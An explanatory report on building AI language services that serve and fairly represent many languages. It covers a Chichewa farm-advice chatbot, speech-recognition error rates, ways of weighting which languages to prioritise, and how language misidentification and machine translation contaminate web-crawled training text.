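# Designing AI services that work for, and fairly represent, many languages and cultures

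## What inclusive and representative design means

Inclusive and representative design means building artificial intelligence (AI) services that people can use in the language they speak and that deal accurately with their lives. Most AI services come closest to this in English. The models behind them learn from enormous collections of text, largely from the web, where English predominates, according to the World Bank's *Words and worlds*. English is the foremost of the dominant languages, which supply a large share of the data and tests companies use to build AI. Leading models effectively serve only a small percentage of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment of September 2026 to bring AI tools to 3.4 billion more people within five years.

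A farmer in southern Malawi who speaks Chichewa but no English can ask a chatbot over WhatsApp about caterpillars in her maize. The chatbot, Ulangizi (Chichewa for "adviser"), has taken such questions since 2024. Opportunity International, a charity that offers small loans and training to poor households, built it.

Most small farmers in Malawi have no smartphone, and Mshale's *How AI is helping some small scale farmers weather a changing climate* (2025) reports that electricity and internet service in the countryside are patchy at best. So the charity trains local farmers as agents and gives them phones to put other farmers' questions to the service. Speech also matters, because around 30% of Malawians do not read or write. NVIDIA's *AI Chatbot Delivers Multilingual Support to African Farmers* describes how the service handles a voice note. (NVIDIA makes the chips that run the service, so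 it is not a neutral source, but its account is the most technical one.) Software transcribes the recording and translates it into English. A search program looks for relevant passages in the agriculture ministry's 450-page production manual. A language model turns those passages into an answer, translates it into Chichewa and returns it as text or audio.

Each step works on the output of the one before it, so an early mistake carries through to the final answer. The best records of such mistakes come from India and concern Hindi, which has far more data than Chichewa. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the most common confusions in farmers' recordings. *Davā* (medicine or pesticide) came out as *dāvā* (a claim) 335 times, and *khād* (fertilizer) came out as *khādya* (food) 194 times. No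 later step caught these errors, so farmers got confident answers to questions they hadn't asked.

Translation adds errors of its own. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, followed five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In one case, the Hindi word a speaker used for "mushroom" became a similar-sounding word, which was then translated as "mosquitoes". Spelling variants of the Hindi word for paddy were translated as "money".

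Opportunity International's *Farmers Get Agricultural Information Through Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that Ulangizi answered 84% of queries in a pilot with about 150 users, and that 95% of users found the answers accurate. But the voice feature drew 65% of all suggestions for improvement. Government farm advisers, who know more about agriculture than the charity's agents, also rated the answers as less accurate than the agents did. I would give more weight to the advisers' ratings, because users who need advice are poorly placed to judge its accuracy.

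### Four meanings of "inclusive"

Calling Ulangizi inclusive can mean that it accepts Chichewa, that it works as well in Chichewa as in English, that its content fits Malawian lives without stereotyping, or that Chichewa speakers had a say in how the charity built it. Meeting one of these criteria does not show that it meets the others.

A service can accept a language and still be useless in it. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) asked several models to write sentences in Kanuri, which has about 9.6 million native speakers in West and Central Africa. OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, produced fluent text. Seven of the ten native speakers who rated it gave it an average of 1.4 or less out of 7, while the other three ranked it above every other model. The lead reviewer said the ratings differed because the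 text was good Hausa, a different language from the same region. A list of the languages a service claims to support, called its *coverage*, would still have included Kanuri.

A service can also work well in a language and still provide unsuitable content. The services that Collis and colleagues followed ran fairly smoothly in Swahili and Hindi, but most of the reliable farming material existed only in English, and translating it could not add crops that it left out. Half of the farmers who had not acted on the advice said they could not get or afford what it required. Stereotyping is the same kind of failure. A program could write stories in flawless Chichewa and still misrepresent Malawians by putting every Malawian character in a mud hut with a hoe.

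The reverse also happens. An English-only Ulangizi could have kept all of the ministry's thoroughly Malawian manual and still shut out most of the country. English is Malawi's official language, but in the 2008 census only 26% of people over 14 could speak it, according to Translators without Borders' *Language data for Malawi*.

Opportunity International's staff designed Ulangizi with its farmer agents and the ministry, and together they chose to offer local language in both text and voice. Voice worked worst. Consultation had helped the team choose the right feature, but it couldn't provide the recordings needed to build it. A company could also train an excellent Chichewa speech recogniser on old radio programmes without asking any listeners what it should be for. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to this approach even when the product is good. In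 the MacArthur Foundation's *Building a more equitable AI design for underrepresented languages*, she argues that technology should adapt to people, and her institute trains local specialists to build it.

The word *bias* also has several meanings. Bias in access means that a group can't use a service. Bias in quality means that they can use it but it works less well for them. This is usually measured by the *quality gap*, the difference in performance between a dominant language and another language on the same task. Bias in portrayal means that a group is misdescribed, which can harm people who never use the service. For example, an English-language chatbot might misdescribe Malawians to a reader in London. These biases need different remedies, and reducing one can worsen another. Adding Chichewa to a menu reduces bias in access, but if the Chichewa version is poor, people who previously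 had no adviser will get bad advice. The Center for Global Development makes the related argument that reaching languages is not enough, and that the aim must be to reach people with services.

### How a language model is made, and how people test it

A language model is a program that predicts text. To build one, developers gather text, mostly from web pages, and use language-identification software to guess each page's language. They then split the text into *tokens*, pieces that are often shorter than a word. A common English word is usually one token, but a long Chichewa verb may be split into several because developers derive the set of tokens from text that contains much more English than Chichewa.

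The next step is training, in which the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue a text on most subjects, and it does this best in the languages that made up most of the training data.

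After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In *post-training*, developers give it examples of instructions with good replies, then adjust it further according to how people or other models rate its answers. The model acquires its conversational manner and learns to decline harmful requests during this training. If the examples are mostly in English and the raters are mostly English speakers, its manner will mostly reflect English-speaking norms. Speech recognisers learn in a broadly similar way, but the usual method needs recordings with matching transcripts, which are much scarcer than text.

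To compare models, researchers use a *benchmark*: a fixed set of tasks with reference answers and a rule for scoring. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, assembled one for speech from about 199,000 recorded clips in 39 African languages, Chichewa among them under its other name, Nyanja. One of their scores is the *word error rate*:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

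A word error rate of 0% is perfect, and words the system adds can push the rate above 100%. Of the 52 models that Muchai and colleagues tested, eleven had a median word error rate between 32% and 54%. The other 41, including 22 multilingual models, had medians of 96% or higher. Commercial-grade systems for well-resourced languages typically have rates of 5–15%, according to *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026).

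These figures should be read with caution. DeRenzi and colleagues advise against comparing word error rates between languages, because a single word carries more meaning in some than in others. A Chichewa verb can hold the subject, tense and object of a sentence, and one wrong letter makes the whole verb count as an error. Their own Chichewa recogniser got about 35% of words wrong on one test but under 8% of characters, which suggests that many of the "wrong" words were nearly right. Word error rate can also make a recogniser look better than it is. A recogniser that gets nine words right in a ten-word question has an error rate of only 10%, but if the word it missed was "pesticide", the meaning of the question is lost.

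### Low-resource languages, dialects and scripts

A *low-resource language* is one with little digital text, speech, software or test material, however many people speak it. Chichewa, for example, has more than 20 million speakers but is almost entirely absent from the digital world, according to a World Bank workshop notice (2025). DeRenzi and colleagues estimate 9.7 million, but they count only first-language speakers, and many people in the region speak Chichewa as a second language. ITWeb's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models* reports that about 70% of Malawians speak it and that it is also widespread in Zambia, Mozambique and Zimbabwe.

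Data for some languages is scarce partly because it was never written down. A language accumulates a lot of digital text when governments, universities and businesses write in it every day, and in Malawi much of that writing is in English. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that language resources are concentrated in languages that have both many speakers and an institutional role, while small and endangered languages are mostly ignored. Mnela, a Malawian entrepreneur, told the Daily Maverick that most indigenous knowledge is not properly documented and that even less of it is online. Collis and colleagues add that better technology for languages with little data may not earn enough to attract private investment.

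The recordings that do exist may lack accurate transcripts. DeRenzi and colleagues found just 34 hours of usable Chichewa recordings for training a speech recogniser, while most systems need several hundred. Yet the World Bank's project in Malawi has collected about 7,000 hours of Chichewa radio, as Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026) reports. DeRenzi and colleagues put the cost of collecting speech data at more than $100 to $150 an hour even in the best case. Five hundred hours would cost at least $50,000, which is modest for one language but very large when multiplied across Africa's 2,300. More hours do not guarantee accuracy either. Keli, Sanogo and colleagues (2026), in *Nufo*, pooled 174 hours of Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and their best model still got 38% of words wrong.

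A *dialect* is the form of a language that a particular region or group uses. No purely linguistic test separates dialects from languages, and the distinction is often political. A service that works well in one variety may not work well in another. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design AI agents for a world of many voices?* gives an invented example in which a Brazilian woman, panicked about an eviction notice, calls her bank and speaks in regional, informal Portuguese. The bank's system, built on English and formal European Portuguese, classifies her call as routine.

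Chichewa offers a real example, though a less clear one. The recogniser that got 35% of words wrong on one test got only 20% wrong on another, whose recordings came from the same Zambian collection as most of the recogniser's training data. Dialect may explain part of the difference, but so may subject matter, since the harder test includes sentences about milliseconds and the official language of Barcelona.

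A *script* is a writing system, such as the Latin alphabet or Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. A language can have more than one script. People write Hausa, for example, in both Latin and Arabic letters. Muchai and colleagues found their highest character error rate, above 90%, in Arabic, which has more data than most languages in their benchmark, and they conclude that script can matter more than the amount of data. I think the figure overstates the effect of script, because it pools all 52 models, including 19 trained only on English, which would get nearly every Arabic character wrong however clear the recording. When the researchers removed those models, the differences between language families remained, though they were slightly weaker.

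Spelling can vary even within one script. Writers of Dholuo, a Kenyan language, use both *sa* and *saa* for the same word, and a benchmark that lists only one counts the other as a mistake. When native speakers checked 19 frequent "errors" made by a Dholuo recogniser, they judged that none was an error.

### Where the idea came from

Inclusive and representative design draws on three older lines of thought. The first is language rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 protects the right of linguistic minorities to use their own language. The second is accessible design, which began as design for disabled people. The architect Ronald Mace and others argued that buildings and products should suit the widest range of people from the start, rather than be adapted afterwards. The third and most recent is research on fairness in language technology. It dealt at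 first largely with how programs portrayed people in English, for instance by linking "programmer" to men and "homemaker" to women.

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020), Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data each had. Class 0, "The Left-Behinds", has almost no data, and the paper calls lifting these languages into the digital world a "probably impossible effort". Class 3, "The Rising Stars", had gained from methods that learn from unlabelled text. Class 4, "The Underdogs", has plenty of data and an active research community, and class 5 holds the languages that benefit from every advance.

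Current papers still use the classes, often as shorthand for how hard a language will be to work with. The classes retain some predictive value. Of the ten languages that DeRenzi and colleagues studied, Kanuri and Kinande, both in class 0, had the worst synthetic text. But the classes reflect the data that existed around 2020, and DeRenzi and colleagues call them partially outdated. They also omit some languages, including Dholuo, which has about five million speakers.

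## Choosing which languages to serve

Joshi and colleagues' classes show roughly how much data a language has, but not which language a team should add next, and no team can add them all. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 languages in use. More than half the world's people use 23 of them, while roughly 40% of the languages are endangered, often with fewer than 1,000 users left. A company that wants to reach the most people will start with a very different list from one that wants to support as many languages as possible.

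### Where developers have put their effort

So far, developers have followed neither aim closely. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, took 6,003 languages, living and extinct, that have at least one documented word and a known location. They counted the models and datasets available for each on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them, using archived snapshots for each year from 2020. When they ranked the languages by number of models, the counts followed a power law:

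x(k) = C ÷ k^a

Here x(k) is the number of models for the language at rank k, C is a constant, and the exponent a sets how fast the number of models falls as rank increases. If a were 1, the tenth language would have a tenth as many models as the first. A single exponent did not fit the whole list. The exponent was 0.89 up to rank 116, so doubling the rank cuts the number of models by about 46%. Beyond that rank, the exponent was 1.69, so doubling the rank cuts it by about 69%.

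Occhini and colleagues also calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It would be 0 if every language had the same number of models and close to 1 if one language had them all. They found a coefficient of 0.910, or 0.966 without multilingual models, which count once for every language their makers list. Much of the model count for smaller languages therefore comes from being on those lists.

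The number of speakers accounts for only about 30% of the variation in model counts (R² = 0.304, with both on a logarithmic scale). On average, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin, which tens of millions of people speak, has far fewer models than its size would suggest. Breton, a small Celtic language of north-western France, has many more models for its size than Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest languages. Esperanto, an invented language with almost no native speakers, also has a disproportionately large number of models.

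The wealth of a language's users seems to matter more than their number. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, found that the approximate GDP of a language's users was a better predictor of how many research papers dealt with it than the number of users. They also found that papers covering more languages did not receive more citations, so researchers had little professional reason to look beyond English. Existing text matters too. In one of Occhini and colleagues' analyses, the strongest predictor of how many models a language had was whether it had a Bible translation, so missionaries' priorities may still be shaping developers' choices.

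Occhini and colleagues caution that a listed model shows that someone has worked on a language, not that the model is good. The Center for Global Development makes a similar complaint about companies' coverage figures. A benchmark at least lets outsiders check whether a model works, but few languages have one. By rank 196, a language's chance of having even one benchmark had fallen below 50%. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), an index of resources for 8,168 languages, found only 210 of them in any of nine multilingual benchmarks.

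The same caution applies to another of Occhini and colleagues' findings. They counted the speakers of every language supported by at least one of eight commercial chat models, and compared that total's growth with the spread of mobile phones, broadband, personal computers and electric vehicles. Language models spread fastest, but growth then slowed and developers turned to refining models for languages that already had them. However, this method counts people as reached once a company supports their language, even if the model works poorly in it or they have no phone to use it on.

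### What readiness can and cannot show

To help funders and developers choose which languages to serve, Occhini and colleagues built the EQUATE index. It scores each language on its AI resources (such as text, recordings and existing models), digital infrastructure (such as phones and connection speeds) and social and economic conditions (such as schooling and income). The index combines the three scores by multiplying them and taking the cube root. This geometric mean penalizes a serious weakness in one area more than an ordinary average would. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The index then lowers the result for each yes-or-no feature that is missing.

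On this measure, 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, look ready for language technology but have fewer than three models or tools. The index also identifies languages with little online text whose speakers are well connected. One is Darija, or Moroccan Arabic, spoken by more than 90% of Morocco's roughly 40 million people. Developers have tended to work on Modern Standard Arabic instead, reasoning that more people can use it.

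A list like this is useful to a funder looking for neglected languages where a modest grant could achieve a lot. Its serious drawback as a general order of priority is that it favours people who already have phones, schools and incomes, so the poorest come last. It may also score remote minorities too high, because where a region has no figures, the index uses the average of the country's other regions. Where a whole country has none, it uses figures from a country at a similar level of development. The weights come from two panels of experts, 28 in language technology and 20 in technology adoption. Each panel had one member based in Nigeria and two in India, and most of the others worked in Europe or North America.

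A high score also doesn't mean that speakers want the technology. Occhini and colleagues say that the index measures whether developers could build it, and that only direct work with a community can establish whether they should. A well-connected community might prefer to spend the money on teachers, or to keep its recordings away from outsiders.

A single overall score is also imprecise for a team with a particular product in mind. ABAQUS combines six kinds of resource, including web text, translated text, dictionaries and benchmarks. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared its scores with how well systems performed, the best single resource always predicted performance better than the combined score. For machine translation, the correlation with performance was 0.49 for presence in large text collections and 0.37 for the combined score. A team planning a translation service would do better to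 check each language's presence in those collections.

### Counting speakers or counting languages

Feasibility aside, a team has to decide whose benefit counts. Blasi and colleagues proposed a measure that makes this choice explicit. They define a system's usefulness in a language as its score on a task divided by the best possible score. They then give each language a weight, called demand, based on its number of speakers, n:

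demand = n^t ÷ (the sum of n^t over all languages)

Total benefit is the sum, over all languages, of demand times usefulness. It ranges from 0, when nobody benefits, to 1, when the technology is perfect in every language. Choosing the exponent t, which sets how languages are weighted, is a moral decision. Setting t to 1 counts every speaker equally, setting it to 0 counts every language equally, however few people speak it, and values in between are compromises.

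Suppose that three languages have 900 million, 90 million and 10 million speakers, and that a service has a usefulness of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 in them. Counting speakers equally gives

(0.90 × 1.0) + (0.09 × 0.6) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.955

and counting languages equally gives

(1.0 + 0.6 + 0.1) ÷ 3 = 0.567

The same service looks almost finished by one count and just over half finished by the other. When t is 0.5, the total is 0.844.

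The weighting also affects what the team should do next. The table shows how much total benefit would rise if the team made the service perfect in one more language.

| Language | Usefulness now | Gain if speakers count equally (t = 1) | Gain if languages count equally (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million speakers | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 million speakers | 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.133 |
| 10 million speakers | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.300 |

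Counting speakers puts the middle language first, and counting languages puts the smallest first. The order switches when t is about 0.37.

Priorities among real languages shift in the same way. When t was 1, Blasi and colleagues' priorities included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, where even a small improvement reaches hundreds of millions of people. Intermediate values favoured widely spoken but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. As t approached 0, the priorities moved to languages of small communities, such as Warlpiri in Australia and North Sami in northern Europe. The rankings are out of date because they reflect systems from 2021 and earlier, but the arithmetic behind the shift still holds.

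The measure leaves out cost, which a real team has to consider. It also assumes that a system with half the score brings half the benefit, although Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may be less simple. For example, a farm advice service that gets half its answers wrong may be worse than none. Finally, the measure treats all speakers of a language alike, but when Blasi and colleagues looked within Swahili, they found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to coastal speakers in Tanzania than to speakers in Kenya.

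The argument for counting speakers is that people, rather than languages, use AI services and are affected by the answers. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, sets t at 1 for this reason. Google appears to follow a similar principle. According to UN Geneva (2025), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that the company was working toward 1,000 of the world's most spoken languages.

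Languages are also hard to count. Blasi and colleagues put the total at about 6,500, against 7,164 in Ethnologue and 8,168 in ABAQUS. Malay scores only 24 out of 100 in ABAQUS despite a listed population of about 250 million, because developers label most data from that group of closely related varieties as Indonesian, which ranks 11th in the world. If every language counts equally, reclassifying two dialects as separate languages doubles their combined weight without helping their speakers. *UniMax* (2023), which proposes dividing training text almost evenly among languages, raises the same doubt about its own method. The language may be the wrong unit for dividing text, even if equal shares look fairer.

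Still, counting only speakers can leave many people poorly served. In the example, the total is 0.955 even though the service barely works for 10 million people. They could wait indefinitely for improvements, because very large languages always have some flaw left to fix. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) warns that AI could speed up the abandonment of smaller languages if it works well only in dominant ones. Total benefit at t = 1 would hardly reflect the loss of a language, because its speakers would then be counted under a better-served one.

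Another approach is to put the worst-served languages first. Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls and recommend it for choosing between models. They compare two older models on a grammar-labelling task. One averaged 72.6 across languages and the other 72.3, so choosing by average, as is usual, would favour the first. But the first model's lowest score in any language was 15.9 and the second's was 43.1, a gap of 27 points that few people would accept for a 0.3-point gain in the average.

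The rule works less well for deciding which languages to include, because a team can raise its lowest score by dropping the language that has it. Teams should choose the languages on other grounds, then use the lowest score to judge how well they are serving them. Publishing more than one total also helps. *GlobalBench* (2023), a project that tracks progress in language technology, reports the benefit by speakers and by languages, along with a Gini coefficient and a ranking of the most under-served languages.

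### People with no other language to use

Blasi and colleagues' measure treats each language's speakers as if they spoke no other language. According to *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022), at least half the world's population speaks more than one language. Accounting for this can completely change which languages take priority.

In the same three-language example, suppose that 80 million of the 90 million speakers of the middle language are also comfortable in the largest one, but only 1 million of the 10 million speakers of the smallest are. These bilingual speakers already have a perfect service. The remaining 10 million speakers of the middle language each lose 0.4 of the possible benefit, equivalent to 4 million people with no service at all. The remaining 9 million speakers of the smallest language each lose 0.9, equivalent to 8.1 million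 people with no service. The smallest language now comes first, even though every person still counts equally.

For a service that gives information or advice, this is the most defensible way to count, because it keeps the focus on people and directs effort to those who have no good alternative. But it is hard to find out how many there are. *MuBench* (2025), a benchmark in 61 languages, reports that these languages cover just over 60% of the world's population by native speakers, and more than 99% once second-language speakers are included. The higher figure is hard to believe. It probably comes from adding up each language's speakers, which counts a person who speaks three of them three times. It may also include people who can bargain in a second language but can't describe a symptom in it. Symons (2021), in *Leaving no one behind, whatever their language*, a presentation for the language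 charity CLEAR Global, estimates that around half the world's people do not speak "the languages of power".

Bird draws a more radical conclusion from multilingualism. He rejects the idea that all languages equally deserve technology, and argues that developers should concentrate on standardised languages and on *contact languages*, which people from different language groups use with one another. A tsunami warning, for example, needs machine translation only between major languages, because local people who speak both a contact language and a local one can pass it on and adapt it. During the pandemic, an instruction to "stand apart from each other" made little sense to Aboriginal Australians in overcrowded houses, where "stay in your family groups" would have worked better. Bird adds that when information has to travel the other way, the obstacle is often software that can't handle the local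 variety of the contact language, even when that language is English.

Relying on go-betweens would save a great deal of money, and Ulangizi's farmer agents already do something similar in Malawi. But the people who most need a go-between may have the least choice about who it is. According to the GSMA, the mobile phone operators' association, women, older people, disabled people and ethnic minorities have less access to education, and so fewer chances to learn a second language. Go-betweens suit public warnings much better than private questions, because a woman who has to ask about contraception through a neighbour may decide not to ask.

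*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* would prioritise languages that are marginalised but still vigorous, which are likely to include many whose speakers have no good alternative. Endangered languages would come lower, since most of their remaining speakers use another language every day. That is a reason to offer these speakers something different, such as help with recording or teaching their language, if they want it. Counting languages equally makes more sense for this work, because its purpose is to keep each language in use.

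No published index can replace asking people what they need. Symons suggests asking which language they mainly use at home, which they prefer for written and for spoken or signed information, and how they like to receive it. The answers can change what a team builds as well as which languages it serves. *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025) cites interviews with experts on creoles (languages that grew out of contact between others) and with 37 people from communities that speak them. Speech transcription emerged from those interviews as a critical unmet need, which a team could not have learned from the number of speakers or a readiness score.

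## Text gathered from the web and its errors

Once a team has chosen a language, the cheapest source of text in it is usually the web. Most teams don't crawl the web themselves but start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly saves copies of billions of pages and gives them away. Software then sorts the pages by language, removes duplicates and throws out pages that look like junk. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) put 96 of these crawls through a single pipeline and published 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 203 of those combinations have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

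### Sorting pages by language

A crawler can save only what people publish openly, so it misses private messages. Most web pages carry no language label, so a language-identification program, or classifier, has to infer the language. Commonly used classifiers do this from short runs of letters, such as "the" and "ing", which are strong clues for English. Classifiers built on larger neural networks can be more accurate, but Penedo and colleagues judged them too slow and expensive for a whole crawl.

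A language classifier can label text only with the languages on its list. GlotLID, which was used to build FineWeb2, covers about 1,900. Text in any other language is either discarded or mislabelled as a related language. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) tried to collect Uyghur pages but got mostly Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because they had trained their classifier to recognise those two languages only in Cyrillic.

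The classifier also gives each guess a confidence score, and developers discard pages that score below a cutoff. Older collections used one cutoff for every language. Penedo and colleagues tested different cutoffs by training small models on the remaining pages. Arabic models did best when the cutoff removed about 5% of pages, and Swahili models when it removed roughly two-thirds, so a cutoff that suits one language can work poorly for another.

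### Why other languages swamp a rare one

Even a very accurate language classifier can produce a collection that is almost entirely in the wrong language. Suppose one web page in 100,000 is in a certain language, and a classifier finds all of those pages and mislabels only 0.1% of other pages as being in that language. From 10 million pages, it collects the 100 that are in the language and about 10,000 that aren't, so only about 1% of the collection is correct.

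The general formula is

genuine share = (x × r) ÷ (x × r + (1 − x) × f)

where x is the share of all pages that are in the language, r is the share of those pages that the classifier finds, and f is the *false positive rate*, the share of other pages that it wrongly accepts. When x is tiny, f decides almost everything. For even half of the collection to be genuine in this example, f would have to fall to one in 100,000.

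Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they use similar amounts of text in each language. If half the test pages were in the language, 99.9% of the pages this classifier accepted would be genuine. Even at GlotLID's average false positive rate of 0.006% across 1,351 languages, far below the example's 0.1%, only about 14% of the collection would be genuine.

Caswell and colleagues at Google tried to build a collection of web text in a thousand languages. Their language classifiers scored above 90% on average in tests. But when people read the collected pages, they found that for many of the smaller languages, only around 5% were in the right language.

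The errors also followed patterns. Half of the text labelled as Oromo, one of Ethiopia's largest languages, consisted of English sentences that used the word "essay" at least three times. The letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo, and the web has many advertisements for essay-writing services. Much of the text labelled as Chechen was Russian typed with a space between every letter. When a language is rare on the web, text labelled as that language can include many pages with the same kind of error, so a few odd pages in a sample may mean there are thousands more.

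### Duplicates and filters

Removing duplicates is mostly harmless. The usual method compares short sequences of words and keeps one page from each group of near-copies. This matters a lot for small languages, because the same few sites turn up in crawl after crawl. For *HPLT 3.0*, a collection in almost 200 languages and scripts, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates across all crawls at once for nearly every language, rather than only within each crawl as in the previous version. The number of languages that drew at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven.

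Removing duplicates can't add variety. In 70% of FineWeb2's language and script combinations, most of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a collection will learn from religious stories and encyclopedia entries, but may get no examples of everyday writing, such as a complaint about a bus. Removing duplicates also misses a page that a company has machine-translated into 50 languages, because each version is the only copy in its language.

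FineWeb2 then filters out pages with too few words, too much repetition, or unusually long or short words. Limits chosen for English don't suit every language, so Penedo and colleagues based many of the filters' limits on each language's Wikipedia. They also required every page to contain at least two of the language's most common words, which should have removed pages in the wrong language.

The common-word filter failed badly for Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million native speakers and little presence online. The pipeline gathered 2 terabytes of supposed Dagbani, most of it English and German, and the filter removed very little because its list of common Dagbani words was full of English ones. Editors of small Wikipedias often copy articles from the English edition and leave them untranslated until someone has time, and the software had counted the English words in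 those articles as Dagbani. After the researchers cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the filter removed more than 99% of the collection.

They then checked other languages for the same problem. For each language, they listed words that occur in that language at least 85% of the time, and counted the pages that had none of them. By this measure, about a third of 1,900 languages had data that was more than 10% contaminated. This is an estimate, because a list can be too strict. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, shares so much vocabulary with English that its list was short and excluded good pages. The researchers restored those whose web addresses contained terms such as "naija" or "pidgin".

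For the contaminated languages, they removed pages that contained none of the listed words. Native speakers of three languages then labelled 2,000 randomly chosen documents each to measure the effect of this filtering.

| Language | Genuine before | Genuine after | Genuine pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

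The remedy worked well for Bavarian. The Gilaki collection improved thirteenfold, but nearly three-quarters of it was still wrong. Moroccan Arabic hardly improved because the text used to train the classifier represents it poorly. The language may therefore be harder to add than the EQUATE index suggests.

Despite these problems, models trained on FineWeb2 did better than models trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of the 14 languages tested. But none of the 14 is a very small language, because hardly any suitable tests exist for such languages.

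### What speakers find when they look

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) ran eight classifiers on web text, the kind they have to sort, and on several older tests. More than 80 annotators, mostly language-technology researchers working in languages they speak, labelled 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 languages. The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 100. It combines the share of text assigned to a language that is really in that language with the share of text in that language that the classifier finds. GlotLID scored 94.2 on a standard test of clean, professionally translated sentences and 60.4 on the web lines. Counting only the languages it covers, it scored 96.5 on the standard test and 68.6 on the web lines.

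The two tests contain different languages, so the drop does not measure only how hard web text is. It may also understate that difficulty, because the test leaves out pages that every classifier misses. Annotators could label only pages that an existing classifier had picked out, since searching the web at random for a rare language would have been hopeless.

Large language models are not an easy solution to language identification. GPT-5, since superseded, scored 66.6 on African languages, while GlotLID scored 90.6 using a tiny fraction of the computing power. The comparison somewhat overstates GlotLID's advantage because it pooled several tests, including Bible text of the kind GlotLID was trained on.

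The most persistent errors occur between closely related languages. When speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0, they found that 66% to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian. This happened because people write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but the classifier had learned to recognize it only in Cyrillic, so it labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian.

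In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) added Latin-script Serbian to that classifier and also tried accepting a page only when GlotLID gave the same answer. On sentences from parliamentary debates, this raised the share of sentences accepted as Serbian that really were Serbian from 95% to 98%, but it cut the share of Serbian sentences found from 54% to 29%. On posts by Twitter users in the three languages, the two classifiers never agreed, so the combination accepted nothing. Discarding half the text to make the rest cleaner is reasonable for a language with billions of words online, but it would leave too little for a language with a few thousand pages.

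In 2022, Kreutzer and colleagues checked 205 finished collections by hand and found that many language labels were wrong. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MAMELOSHNLM*, examined the Yiddish in mC4, a collection that developers have used for years. Google built mC4 from Common Crawl to train a model in 101 languages. The researchers looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic translations of the same site, ran a second classifier over everything, and read samples from hundreds of sites. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% were machine-translated, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet. The machine-translated share is a minimum because translated pages with ordinary addresses could have been missed.

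Languages with more text have problems too. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) found that 1.4 million of the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 came from a network of machine-generated sites on free web hosts. Because the pages are long, they supply 12.3% of the Slovak words. The network barely existed before 2022, and at its height it produced 38.7% of the Slovak documents in a single crawl. A language check would not remove these pages because they are more or less in Slovak.

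### When machine translation becomes training data

Machine-translated pages can also pass one system's errors on to the next. For example, someone might publish an English article translated by a program that handles a small language badly. A crawler saves the page, and a classifier labels it as that language because the letters and many of the words are right. The next model trained on it then learns the mistakes as normal usage. Developers also translate training text on purpose, but they know which text they translated and can check it.

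Wikipedia matters most here because it is the largest body of text online for some languages. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) quotes a September 2025 MIT Technology Review report on Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over the Greenlandic Wikipedia about four years earlier. His first act was to delete almost everything in it. The magazine reported that people who did not speak Greenlandic had published virtually every article. The edition has since closed.

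The magazine also examined the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, a related language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers working in four African languages told its reporter that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are estimates rather than systematic counts, but the volunteers' knowledge of their editions is better evidence than a classifier's output.

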